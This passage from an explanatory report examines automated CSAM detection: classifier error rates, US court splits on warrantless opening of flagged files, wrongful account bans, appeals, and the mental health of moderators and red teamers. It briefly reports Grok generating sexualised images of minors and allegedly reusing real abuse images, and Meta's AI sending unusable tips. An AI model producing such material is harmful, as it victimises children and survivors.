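The Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to settle whether the exemption properly balances protecting children against users' rights. It added that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". The lack of such indications is weak evidence that the exemption is proportionate, because the companies had measured so little.

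The report also repeats a statement by Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, that operators can set its CSAM classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if at least one item in 11 is bad. On the platform in the worked example, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct flags, so its precision could not exceed 9%.

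Real services may have an even smaller share of bad items. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified slightly over 26,000 as CSAM, about three in a million. A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 9.6 million of them. The Commission doesn't give the classifier's recall at the 99% setting.

### Published recall figures

A few developers and researchers have published recall figures, or figures close to recall, for CSAM classifiers and for safeguards against weapons misuse.

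| System | Share of bad items caught | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CSAM classifier | About 61% of images tagged as showing Black children, and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported | Images from past cases |
| The Brazilian team's CSAM classifier | About 87% | Federal Police images left out of training |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 82.9% | SecureBio's dangerous biology questions |
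| Anthropic and the NNSA's nuclear classifier | 94.8% | Several hundred invented prompts |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ. The biology figure covers the chatbot's own refusals as well as its monitor, so the monitor alone may have caught fewer or more. The nuclear prompts came from people who already knew which warning signs the classifier was supposed to recognise.

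None of the four figures comes from a random sample of live traffic. The two CSAM tests come closest, because they used real abuse images, but those images had already reached the authorities through reports, automated detection or police seizures. The test sets may therefore contain too few of the images that are hardest to find. If detectors, users and investigators had all overlooked one kind of image, it would not be in either set, and a classifier could miss every example of it without lowering its score.

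## Must a person look before anyone acts on the judgment?

In October 2020, Google's software flagged videos that a man named Stephen Johnson had stored in his Google Drive. It sent NCMEC 19 reports with the videos attached, and no Google employee viewed the videos first. NCMEC's computers added information and forwarded the reports, also without anyone viewing the videos. The reports reached a police detective in Washington, who opened three or four of the videos in December. He seems to have been the first person other than Johnson to see those copies.

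According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a prosecutor then told the detective to get a warrant, but the magistrate judge thought one was unnecessary because Google's staff had viewed the earlier videos that Johnson's matched. The detective then opened all the files and used them to get warrants for Johnson's account and home. A jury convicted Johnson, and he received 90 months in prison.

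By the time of the trial, people had looked at the evidence many times. It is difficult to say whether somebody should have looked before the report reached the police, and American courts disagree about the consequences if nobody did.

### Whether police may open a file that nobody viewed

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching private property. A judge issues one if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment does not restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go beyond it.

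Two Supreme Court cases show the limits of this "private search" rule. In 1984 the Court let drug agents reopen a package that FedEx workers had already opened, because there was a "virtual certainty" that it held nothing else of significance. In 1980 it had ruled against FBI agents who watched misdelivered films. The recipient had read the explicit labels on the boxes but had not watched the films, so the agents learned more than the recipient had.

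Federal appeals courts, each covering its own region or "circuit", have had to decide which case a hash match resembles. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments that matched pictures its employees had seen before. An officer opened them without a warrant, then described them in detail to obtain warrants. The court held that opening them was an unlawful search. EFF, a digital-rights group, explains that the officer learned something new and important by opening them, namely what the pictures showed. In Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy*, Wilson's lawyer likewise says that a picture conveys far more than a hash match does.

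The Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers* (2026) also required a warrant. The Fourth Circuit compared a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police may seize if they suspect it contains something illegal but may not open without a judge's permission. It also reasoned that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so the Google employee's viewing of a stranger's copy of the picture could not reduce Nico Lowers's privacy in his own.

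The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the other way in 2018 and 2020, and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart*. It held that a person had already judged the picture and the computer had only matched it. The court distinguished a hash from the label on a film box because software calculates the hash from the whole file. Google also sends a short code for the type of abuse its reviewer saw. Police who open the file therefore learn more detail, but nothing materially different.

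Each side has a valid point about the technology: the hash identifies the picture almost perfectly, but nobody can work out from it what the picture looks like. The courts disagree instead about whether privacy protects a file's remaining details once police can be nearly certain that the file is illegal, and whether one person's file can lose protection because somebody looked at another person's copy.

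| Court | May police open an exact match that nobody viewed? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (2018) | Yes | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (2020) | Yes | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (2021) | No | No |
| Second Circuit (2024) | No | Yes, because police acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit (2026) | No | Yes, because the link to the unlawful search was too remote |
| Eleventh Circuit (2026) | Yes | Yes |
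| D.C. Circuit (2026) | Undecided | Yes, because the detective relied on a judge's advice |

The split has had a limited effect on the outcomes of these cases. Only Wilson had his conviction overturned, and a California appeals court had upheld the same search in a separate state prosecution. Courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and several judges saw little misconduct to deter. But police who now ignore a clear ruling in their own circuit will find it harder to claim they acted in good faith.

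In January 2026, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's summary, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed police to open a 16-second video that Snapchat's software had matched, although nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed it. Justice Rebecca Dallet objected that Snapchat had not learned from the match what happened in the video, Courthouse News reported. The defendant, Michael Gasper, petitioned the US Supreme Court, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists his petition for the justices' conference of 28 September.

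Another petition could make this dispute irrelevant. Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, ask whether police may search a user's files without a warrant because the user accepted terms letting the company review and disclose them. A concurring judge in Johnson's case thought such terms left Johnson with no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, pointing out that hotel guests expect housekeepers to enter their rooms but don't expect the police. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument from terms of service, police could probably open anything a company reported without a warrant, whether a person, a hash list or a classifier had flagged it.

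### Exact copies, near matches and guesses

All the rulings that let police open unviewed files rely on the accuracy of exact hashes, and even that accuracy needs evidence. In the Lowers case, a government lawyer put the odds of a false match at more than one in 9.2 quintillion, then admitted that no expert had testified to that figure. The Eleventh Circuit had testimony from an investigator and a Google records custodian. Better evidence wouldn't have justified the search of Lowers's files, though, because the Fourth Circuit held that someone must visually inspect the file itself.

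According to FindLaw, the trial judge in Gasper's case had a different objection, that the MD5 hash is "not secure". People can deliberately create two files with the same MD5 value, but only by designing both. Nobody has a practical way to make an innocent picture match one that is already on a list. An offender would first have to get one of the two specially made files onto the list, so this weakness is much less worrying than a reviewer's mistake. The Fourth Circuit cites a case in which Facebook reported correct matches to listed pictures, but those pictures did not meet the federal definition of CSAM, so the two images an FBI agent opened were lawful.

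Johnson's videos raised a harder problem because Google's video tool can report a file if any part of it resembles part of a listed video, even when the rest is harmless. Someone who opens such a file may see private footage that no reviewer has seen. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and declined to do so itself. The odds quoted for exact hashes don't apply to these matches or to perceptual hashes.

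The argument for skipping the warrant is even weaker when a classifier flags a new picture. The Eleventh Circuit described a person judging a picture and a computer later recognising a copy, but here no person has judged the picture. The court expressly left open whether a private search needs any human involvement, so someone could still argue that a very accurate classifier is enough. But "virtual certainty" is a high standard for software that may produce more false alarms than correct flags when abuse images are rare.

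A classifier's guess might not even justify a warrant. The Second Circuit thought that a hash match "may well have established probable cause", in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th*. For a classifier, a careful judge would want to know how often its flags are right on that particular service, but few companies publish data that would show this.

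The judge who concurred in Johnson's case compared Google's algorithms to sniffer dogs, which also detect illegal things without being human. The comparison is a fair defence of the scan but a much less persuasive defence of opening the file. When a dog alerts at a suitcase, police have a reason to ask for a warrant, but they normally can't open the suitcase without one.

### Reports that police cannot use

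A company can avoid the warrant problem by having an employee view flagged pictures before it reports them. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026) summarises a case in which a Google employee did this. Even under the Fourth Circuit's strict rule, police may then look at the same pictures without a warrant.

If nobody at the company has looked at a file, NCMEC usually cannot open it either, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government for this purpose. Google's report on Lowers listed 156 files, of which its reviewer had opened 31. An NCMEC employee opened only the same 31. The detective then opened at least three of the other 125. Opening three of the 31 instead would not have been an unlawful search.

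The Guardian reported in January 2024 that NCMEC and the police needed a warrant to open a report from a company's AI system if no employee had reviewed it, and that getting the warrant could take days or weeks. The volume of reports makes this worse. Google alone sent NCMEC 547,875 in 2020, and by 2024 NCMEC was receiving 20.5 million a year, about 13.8 million of them from Meta's services.

Police also complain about reports they can open. Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* summarises interviews with officers from the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, the police units that handle most of these reports. The officers said some tips from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp described nothing criminal. Others suggested a crime but had vital images, videos or text missing or blacked out. One officer said the number of Instagram tips with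 this problem had "really skyrocketed".

A human reviewer at Meta could remove the first kind of bad report, but would help with the second only if the company also attached the missing evidence. Review alone would not have fixed Amazon's reports either, because investigators could not have learned where the pictures came from by looking at them.

The dispute reached a jury in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over child safety on its platforms. State officials testified that many of Meta's tips were "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, replied that federal reporting law was responsible for the volume of tips. MLex reports that on the day Fallon McNulty of NCMEC testified, jurors heard that Meta was sending NCMEC an overwhelming number of tips while its platform was recommending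 children to groomers.

Sinha's defence is partly right. American law requires companies to report "apparent" CSAM, which the Fourth Circuit takes to include debatable cases. A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report, but faces almost no consequence for a useless report. Still, the law lets Meta have somebody check a doubtful item first, and doesn't require it to leave out the evidence. The state eventually won a judgment worth $942 million, including five years of supervised reform, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026). The case was about Meta's product design and misleading statements, so the judgment doesn't settle who was right about the tips.

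### People accused by mistake

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account, and he lost his email, his photographs and his phone number. Kashmir Hill told his story in The New York Times in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

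Google's software had flagged the photographs, and one of its reviewers had looked at them and agreed. Police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his messages, searches and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google refused to restore the account. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had photographed his son for a paediatrician. Police cleared him too, but Google did not restore his account either.

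These two cases suggest that human review is not a sufficient safeguard. A reviewer looked and still got it wrong, because the facts that mattered were in the messages to the doctor. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. If reviewers see only the flagged picture, a second or third reviewer may well repeat the first one's mistake.

In July 2025, the BBC reported on three people whom Instagram had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 27,000 had signed a petition blaming its AI moderation and its appeals process. Banned users described losing businesses and photographs and fearing that police would come. Meta said it acts against accounts that break its rules and that people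 can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

Nobody outside Meta can say how many of the bans were mistaken. Some people who signed the petition may have been banned for other reasons, and someone who really had shared CSAM would also have reason to sign. The three restored accounts are better evidence, but they show only that Meta reversed those bans after a journalist asked.

Even an accurate report can bring police to the wrong people. Lowers had uploaded his files from his parents' home in Virginia. Officers searched the house about a year later, while a couple and their two younger children were living there, and seized ten devices. They found nothing, because Lowers had moved to another state.

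### Appealing without seeing the evidence

People normally need to know what they are accused of before they can contest it. A banned user may learn only that the account broke a rule on child exploitation, and may have lost access to the flagged picture along with the account. A user who still has a copy could commit a crime by sending it to a lawyer, a journalist or the company's support staff, if the picture turns out to be illegal. An ordinary support agent can't safely open it, so the appeal has to go back to the specialised team that made the original decision. In June 2025 TechCrunch reported that even users who paid Meta for priority support had trouble getting help.

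A criminal defendant has more protection than someone who only loses an account. The defence's experts may examine the material, and a court can exclude evidence or dismiss the charge. In the United States, the account holder has no such right, and federal law protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports to NCMEC.

European users have more options. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their decisions and to offer a free appeal that software alone may not decide. Users can then take the case to a certified outside body, although its ruling doesn't bind the platform. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to handle complaints from people whose accounts they have suspended over supposedly illegal content. But neither law gives outside reviewers a general right to view suspected CSAM, so they may have to judge the company's explanation without seeing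 the picture.

An appeal could still use evidence that anyone may read. Mark had a doctor's messages, a prescription and a police report, and a reviewer could have weighed all three without sending the photographs to anyone new. A company could also tell the user the file's apparent upload time and whether a hash match or a classifier flagged it. A user flagged by a hash match could then challenge the hash list or dispute who had used the account, while a user flagged by a classifier could explain what the picture was. This information might help some offenders learn how detection works, but naming the method alone reveals very little.

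### When somebody should look

Meta could afford to have a person check every report. At a minute each, 13.8 million reports would take 230,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 135 full-time employees. Many reports contain several files, so the number would be higher, but still small for a company of Meta's size.

In much of that work, reviewers would be looking at pictures that analysts had already judged. If 10,000 people uploaded the same listed picture, reviewers would look at the same child's abuse 10,000 more times and hardly ever find a mistake. For exact matches to a carefully checked list, that small chance of finding a mistake seems a poor reason to intrude on the victim again.

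Requiring a warrant need not increase the number of people who view a file. If the company and NCMEC leave a matched file closed and a judge authorises a detective to open it, only the detective has to look. In the usual alternative, a company reviewer, an NCMEC analyst and a detective may all view it.

A warrant takes time, and a child in a new picture may be in danger now. Police can act without one in an emergency, but they may not know there is an emergency until they open the file. This is a good reason for companies to look quickly at anything a classifier flags as new. In the Lowers case, though, a warrant would have added very little delay. NCMEC sent the report to the wrong county, where it sat for almost six months, and the detective who finally opened the files received the report about eight months after Google sent it.

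Removing a picture is also much easier to undo than closing an account or searching a home. A platform could reasonably hide a picture as soon as a classifier flags it, then have a trained person check it before closing the account or reporting the user. That person should be able to see enough of the surrounding conversation to recognise a parent writing to a doctor, even though this means reading more of an innocent family's messages.

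## What looking costs the people who do it

Trained moderators who check flagged pictures for a company spend most of their working time looking at them. Psychiatrists accept that this can make people ill. Since 2013 the main American diagnostic manual has listed repeated exposure at work to the details of traumatic events, including through pictures and video, as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It is much harder to say how often moderators develop PTSD, because most studies use short questionnaires and recruit people who are already in the job.

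### Questionnaire scores and diagnoses

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. On screening questionnaires, which produce some false positives, 25.9% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the threshold for depression.

The team also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical-support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. Five of the 19 moderators passed the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. By the interviewers' standard, at least four of the five positive questionnaire results were wrong. With so few moderators, though, the true rate of PTSD could be as high as about 26%.

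The interviews did show more depression among the moderators. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers, and 11 had ever had major depression, compared with seven of the others. Some may have been depressed before they took the job, and the difference in current mood disorders was gone three months later.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, so self-selection matters less than in most surveys. The moderators completed the CORE-10, which has ten questions about distress in the past week and is scored from 0 to 40. The average score was 10.7, and 24.4% of the moderators had at least moderate distress. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly.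 The weekly and monthly group scored almost the same as those who saw it even less often, so most of the harm may come from daily exposure.

Moderators in Africa scored far worse on the same questionnaire. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 people, nearly all of whom had moderated for Meta or TikTok through outsourcing companies. Their average score was 21.9, and 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, a stricter category than the one Spence and DeMarco used for their 24.4%. The share in this category was 78% among former Meta moderators, 47% among former TikTok moderators and 32% among current TikTok moderators.

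Part of the gap between the two surveys arises because most of the African sample had left the job, whereas Spence and DeMarco surveyed current employees. The current TikTok moderators averaged 17.2, and using their average reduces the gap from about 11 points to 6.5. About two-thirds of the African sample saw distressing material several times a day, but only 29% of Spence and DeMarco's sample saw it daily. If all the TikTok moderators saw it daily, that exposure would account for only about 3 of the remaining 6.5 points, based on Spence and DeMarco's estimate of its effect.

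The rest could reflect worse material, worse working conditions, or the fact that Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited participants through flyers in moderators' online groups. Their interviews give some reason to blame working conditions. Moderators described job advertisements that mentioned "customer service" or "translation", work permits that expired while they were living abroad, and confidentiality agreements that stopped them from talking about the job. In the survey, former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who were unemployed, close to the 5.4 points associated with going from rare exposure to exposure several times a day. However, people in better health may also find work more easily.

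The Guardian reported in December 2024 that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD as part of a lawsuit against Meta and its contractor Sama. A clinical examination is better evidence about one person than a questionnaire score. But these diagnoses can't show how common PTSD is among moderators, because people who sue over an illness are much more likely to have it than their colleagues are.

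In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026, which delayed the case's progress towards trial. In the United States, Meta agreed in 2020 to pay moderators $52 million, but a settlement does not show how many of them became ill from the work.

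Much less is known about hotline analysts. The closest large study, *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 500 American investigators, forensic examiners and other justice workers to find which parts of the work, and which kinds of personal and organisational support, were associated with better or worse mental health. The findings may not apply to hotlines, since an investigator can sometimes see a case through to an arrest and an analyst usually can't. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023) covers work more like the analysts', but it is based on interviews with only 11 commercial moderators who had seen CSAM. The moderators described anger, anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the material.

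### Labelling for OpenAI and xAI

An automatic filter can spare people from reading abuse, but building one usually requires somebody to read a good deal of it first. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the Kenyan labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Four workers told Time that the work had scarred them mentally.

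OpenAI replied that it had understood Sama would limit workers' exposure, offer them counselling and let them refuse material without penalty. Sama said workers could see trained therapists at any time. The workers said sessions were rare and that pressure to be productive made them hard to attend. The companies' and workers' accounts could both be true if the contract promised protections that daily targets kept workers from using.

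Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which it collected images for OpenAI, some of them apparently illegal under American law. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted such images. It also said it had not opened them, so it could not confirm what they showed.

Some of the former labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023 to investigate their conditions. Sama stopped moderating content that year but kept labelling data for AI companies. In April 2026 it announced more than 1,100 redundancies after Meta ended its contract (Kamau, 2026, *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*). Much of that contract was for labelling, but Sama said it would continue its labelling business. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes an investigation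 by Swedish newspapers which found that workers in Nairobi routinely reviewed footage from people's smart glasses.

In 2025, Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers who had helped to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Twelve said they had encountered sexually explicit material, and some had come across AI-made CSAM or users' requests for it. The interviews can't show how common this was, but they suggest that a company's product decisions affect how much of this material its staff must see. Grok had a "spicy" setting for images and video, and the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out that a company that permits a lot of unpleasant material will have more borderline cases to sort out.

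xAI does not appear to have answered the workers' account in any detail. In January 2026, after Grok had made sexualised images of minors, the chatbot's own account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026). A post written by a chatbot is a poor substitute for a statement from its maker, and this one did not deal with the staff. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Musk and xAI did not reply to the newspaper's detailed questions. In September 2026, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), an abuse survivor sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to make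 new ones.

### People who provoke the material themselves

A moderator judges what other people have made, but an AI red teamer helps make the material and then has to record how bad it is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests that having to imagine an attacker's aims may cause problems of its own. It also says there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming, so nobody can yet give rates of PTSD or depression for red teamers to compare with those for moderators.

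*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) proposes protections for red teamers, borrowed from other jobs in which people play a role. One is "de-roling", a routine for leaving the role behind at the end of a session, as an actor might after playing a murderer. The paper also suggests presenting the work as part of protecting the public and giving red teamers more secure jobs. The proposals are reasonable, but they rest on comparisons with other professions, and the paper calls for more empirical research.

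### Blurring, greyscale and partial reveal

A simple way to protect moderators is to show them less of each picture. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) paid online workers to sort nine images each as sexual, graphic or safe. One group saw ordinary images, and two saw images with a fixed blur. The other three groups started with a strong blur. One could reduce it with a slider, another could permanently uncover small areas by clicking, and the third could uncover them briefly by hovering the mouse over them.

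| How workers saw the images | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Said they would feel emotionally drained by the work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Click to uncover | −1.6 | 51% |
| Hover to uncover | +0.4 | 18% |

None of the adjustable designs changed accuracy significantly, and the workers took about as long with every design. Hovering gave nearly the same relief as a strong fixed blur without the loss of accuracy. Clicking seems to have made the task more tiring, probably because workers had to click many times to see enough. But each group had only 30 to 38 people, judging by the percentages, and the workers were imagining how they would feel doing the task full-time, based on nine pictures.

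Das and colleagues describe a test at Google in which greyscale improved working moderators' mood and they still flagged the most violent images, but blurring irritated them. Each moderator had used ordinary images first, so they knew what had changed and may have expected to feel better or worse. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites video research in which blurring and greyscale left accuracy about the same, while a cartoon effect reduced negative emotions.

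Newer experiments with random assignment are less encouraging. In one, 309 online participants judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, in ordinary, greyscale or blurred form. Neither greyscale nor blurring significantly reduced anxiety, low mood or the number of unwanted memories of the images people had later. The blur was mild enough for people to judge the images about as accurately as usual, which may be why it protected them so little. People in the blurred group also said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details. When a second group could choose a format, 70% chose ordinary images, often because they wanted to judge accurately.

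Hovering avoids part of this problem because the moderator can see a small area clearly while the rest stays hidden. Someone checking for a false alarm may need to glance at only one corner. Hovering is the most promising of these tools, but Das and colleagues did not measure intrusive memories, and nobody seems to have tested it on professional moderators over several months.

### Limits on exposure, counselling and colleagues

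Journalists who handle traumatic pictures are sometimes advised to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. This advice had spread to several guides before anyone tested it. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, randomly assigned 202 people to judge disturbing images with or without this instruction, and found that it made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or intrusive memories. They also cite an experiment in which showing experienced moderators cheerful pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks in a simulated task increased their stress.

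The protections employers talk about most have weaker evidence behind them. *Behind the screen*, from the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), recommends limiting exposure, providing adequate breaks and psychological support, and involving workers in decisions. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned working moderators to shorter hours, rotation to other tasks or counselling. A company with several offices could run one fairly easily by introducing a new limit in some offices a few months before the rest.

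Surveys give mixed support for exposure limits. Daily exposure was associated with more distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey, but Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure per day did not reliably predict PTSD or depression. They suggest that employers' limits may explain this. Most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, so few worked long enough hours to reveal any effect. This makes their result a poor argument for removing the limits.

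The evidence for counselling is less consistent than employers suggest. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 61% of moderators said that wellbeing services made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought the services had improved their mental health. Moderators who used the services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but they were no less distressed overall than those who didn't. The most distressed moderators may be the most likely to seek help, which could hide a real benefit. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had markedly worse scores, so employers should at least make sure that managers cannot find out who has seen a counsellor.

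Access to support also varies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported that directly employed moderators in Britain and the United States generally had good support whenever they needed it. TikTok moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their "wellness breaks" to see the company psychologist.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months. Their secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, but their resilience fell slightly. The study did not include similar moderators outside the programme, so its results cannot show whether the programme prevented worse outcomes.

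Colleagues may help more than formal services do. *Content moderator coping strategies* reports a survey in which moderators who sought support from colleagues had less distress and secondary trauma, while using wellbeing services made no clear difference to either. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, people who had told more others about their work had milder symptoms of PTSD and depression. Neither survey proves that talking helps, since people who are unwell often withdraw. But letting moderators discuss the work, without identifying users or victims, would cost an employer very little. The confidentiality agreements that Abdelkadir and colleagues describe forbid such discussion.

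### Who should do the looking

Some people conclude that humans should view almost none of this material. Software can't be traumatised, and nobody has yet shown that any viewing aid or counselling programme prevents harm to working moderators. Hash matching already removes many repeated viewings, and machine judges could remove many more. On this view, an employer that can avoid exposing somebody to abuse imagery should do so, however good its counsellors are.

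Others say that trained specialists can do this work willingly and fairly safely, and that the fault lies in hiding it inside outsourcing companies. Spence and DeMarco's survey partly supports this view. Of the 89 moderators who had come from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. A former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the job was "fine" if the employer explained it clearly beforehand, because some applicants have mental-health problems that the work could make worse. In a UNI Global Union survey of 206 moderators, 81% said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. A union is likely to reach people with complaints, but this is still a large majority.

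Better conditions would probably prevent much of the harm, but not all of it. More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and nearly all worked in a team. They still had more past depression, and slightly more PTSD symptoms, than other technology workers with similar pay. At the company where so many felt better after leaving customer support, about half the moderators saw distressing material less than once a week. The improvement there is encouraging for people who do the work occasionally, but it is weak evidence about an analyst who views CSAM every day.

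Automation can also make the job worse for the moderators who remain, even as it reduces the total amount of viewing. Suppose that 100 moderators each review 1,000 items a week, of which 50 are disturbing. Software takes over 90% of the harmless items and 60% of the disturbing ones, so people view 2,000 disturbing items a week instead of 5,000. But only 11,500 items of any kind are left, and an employer that still expects 1,000 from each person will keep 12 moderators. Each of them will see about 167 disturbing items a week, more than three times as many as before.

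To keep the number at 50, the employer would have to retain 40 moderators and have each review fewer than 300 items. Their work would also be harder, because the software would have settled the obvious cases. Das and colleagues quote a counsellor for moderators in Texas who described people having to pause, rewind and zoom in on a video to see what was happening. A company that judges its staff by items per hour will put the most pressure on them when each item needs more time.

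Researchers at the University of Queensland (2025) want platforms to publish what they spend on in-house and outsourced moderators. Publishing how many disturbing items each moderator sees would be even more useful, because neither the total number of viewings nor the size of the workforce shows this.

Employers can also spread the material among more people, so that nobody sees it every day. If daily exposure causes most of the harm, this could work well for violent footage, which almost any adult may lawfully view. It works less well for dangerous biology, because every extra reader might leak it. For CSAM, it would mean training and authorising more people, and letting more strangers see pictures of the same victims. A small specialist team is probably better there, provided that its members know what the job involves before they accept it, can move to other work without losing pay, and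 have enough colleagues to keep to a daily viewing limit even in busy weeks.
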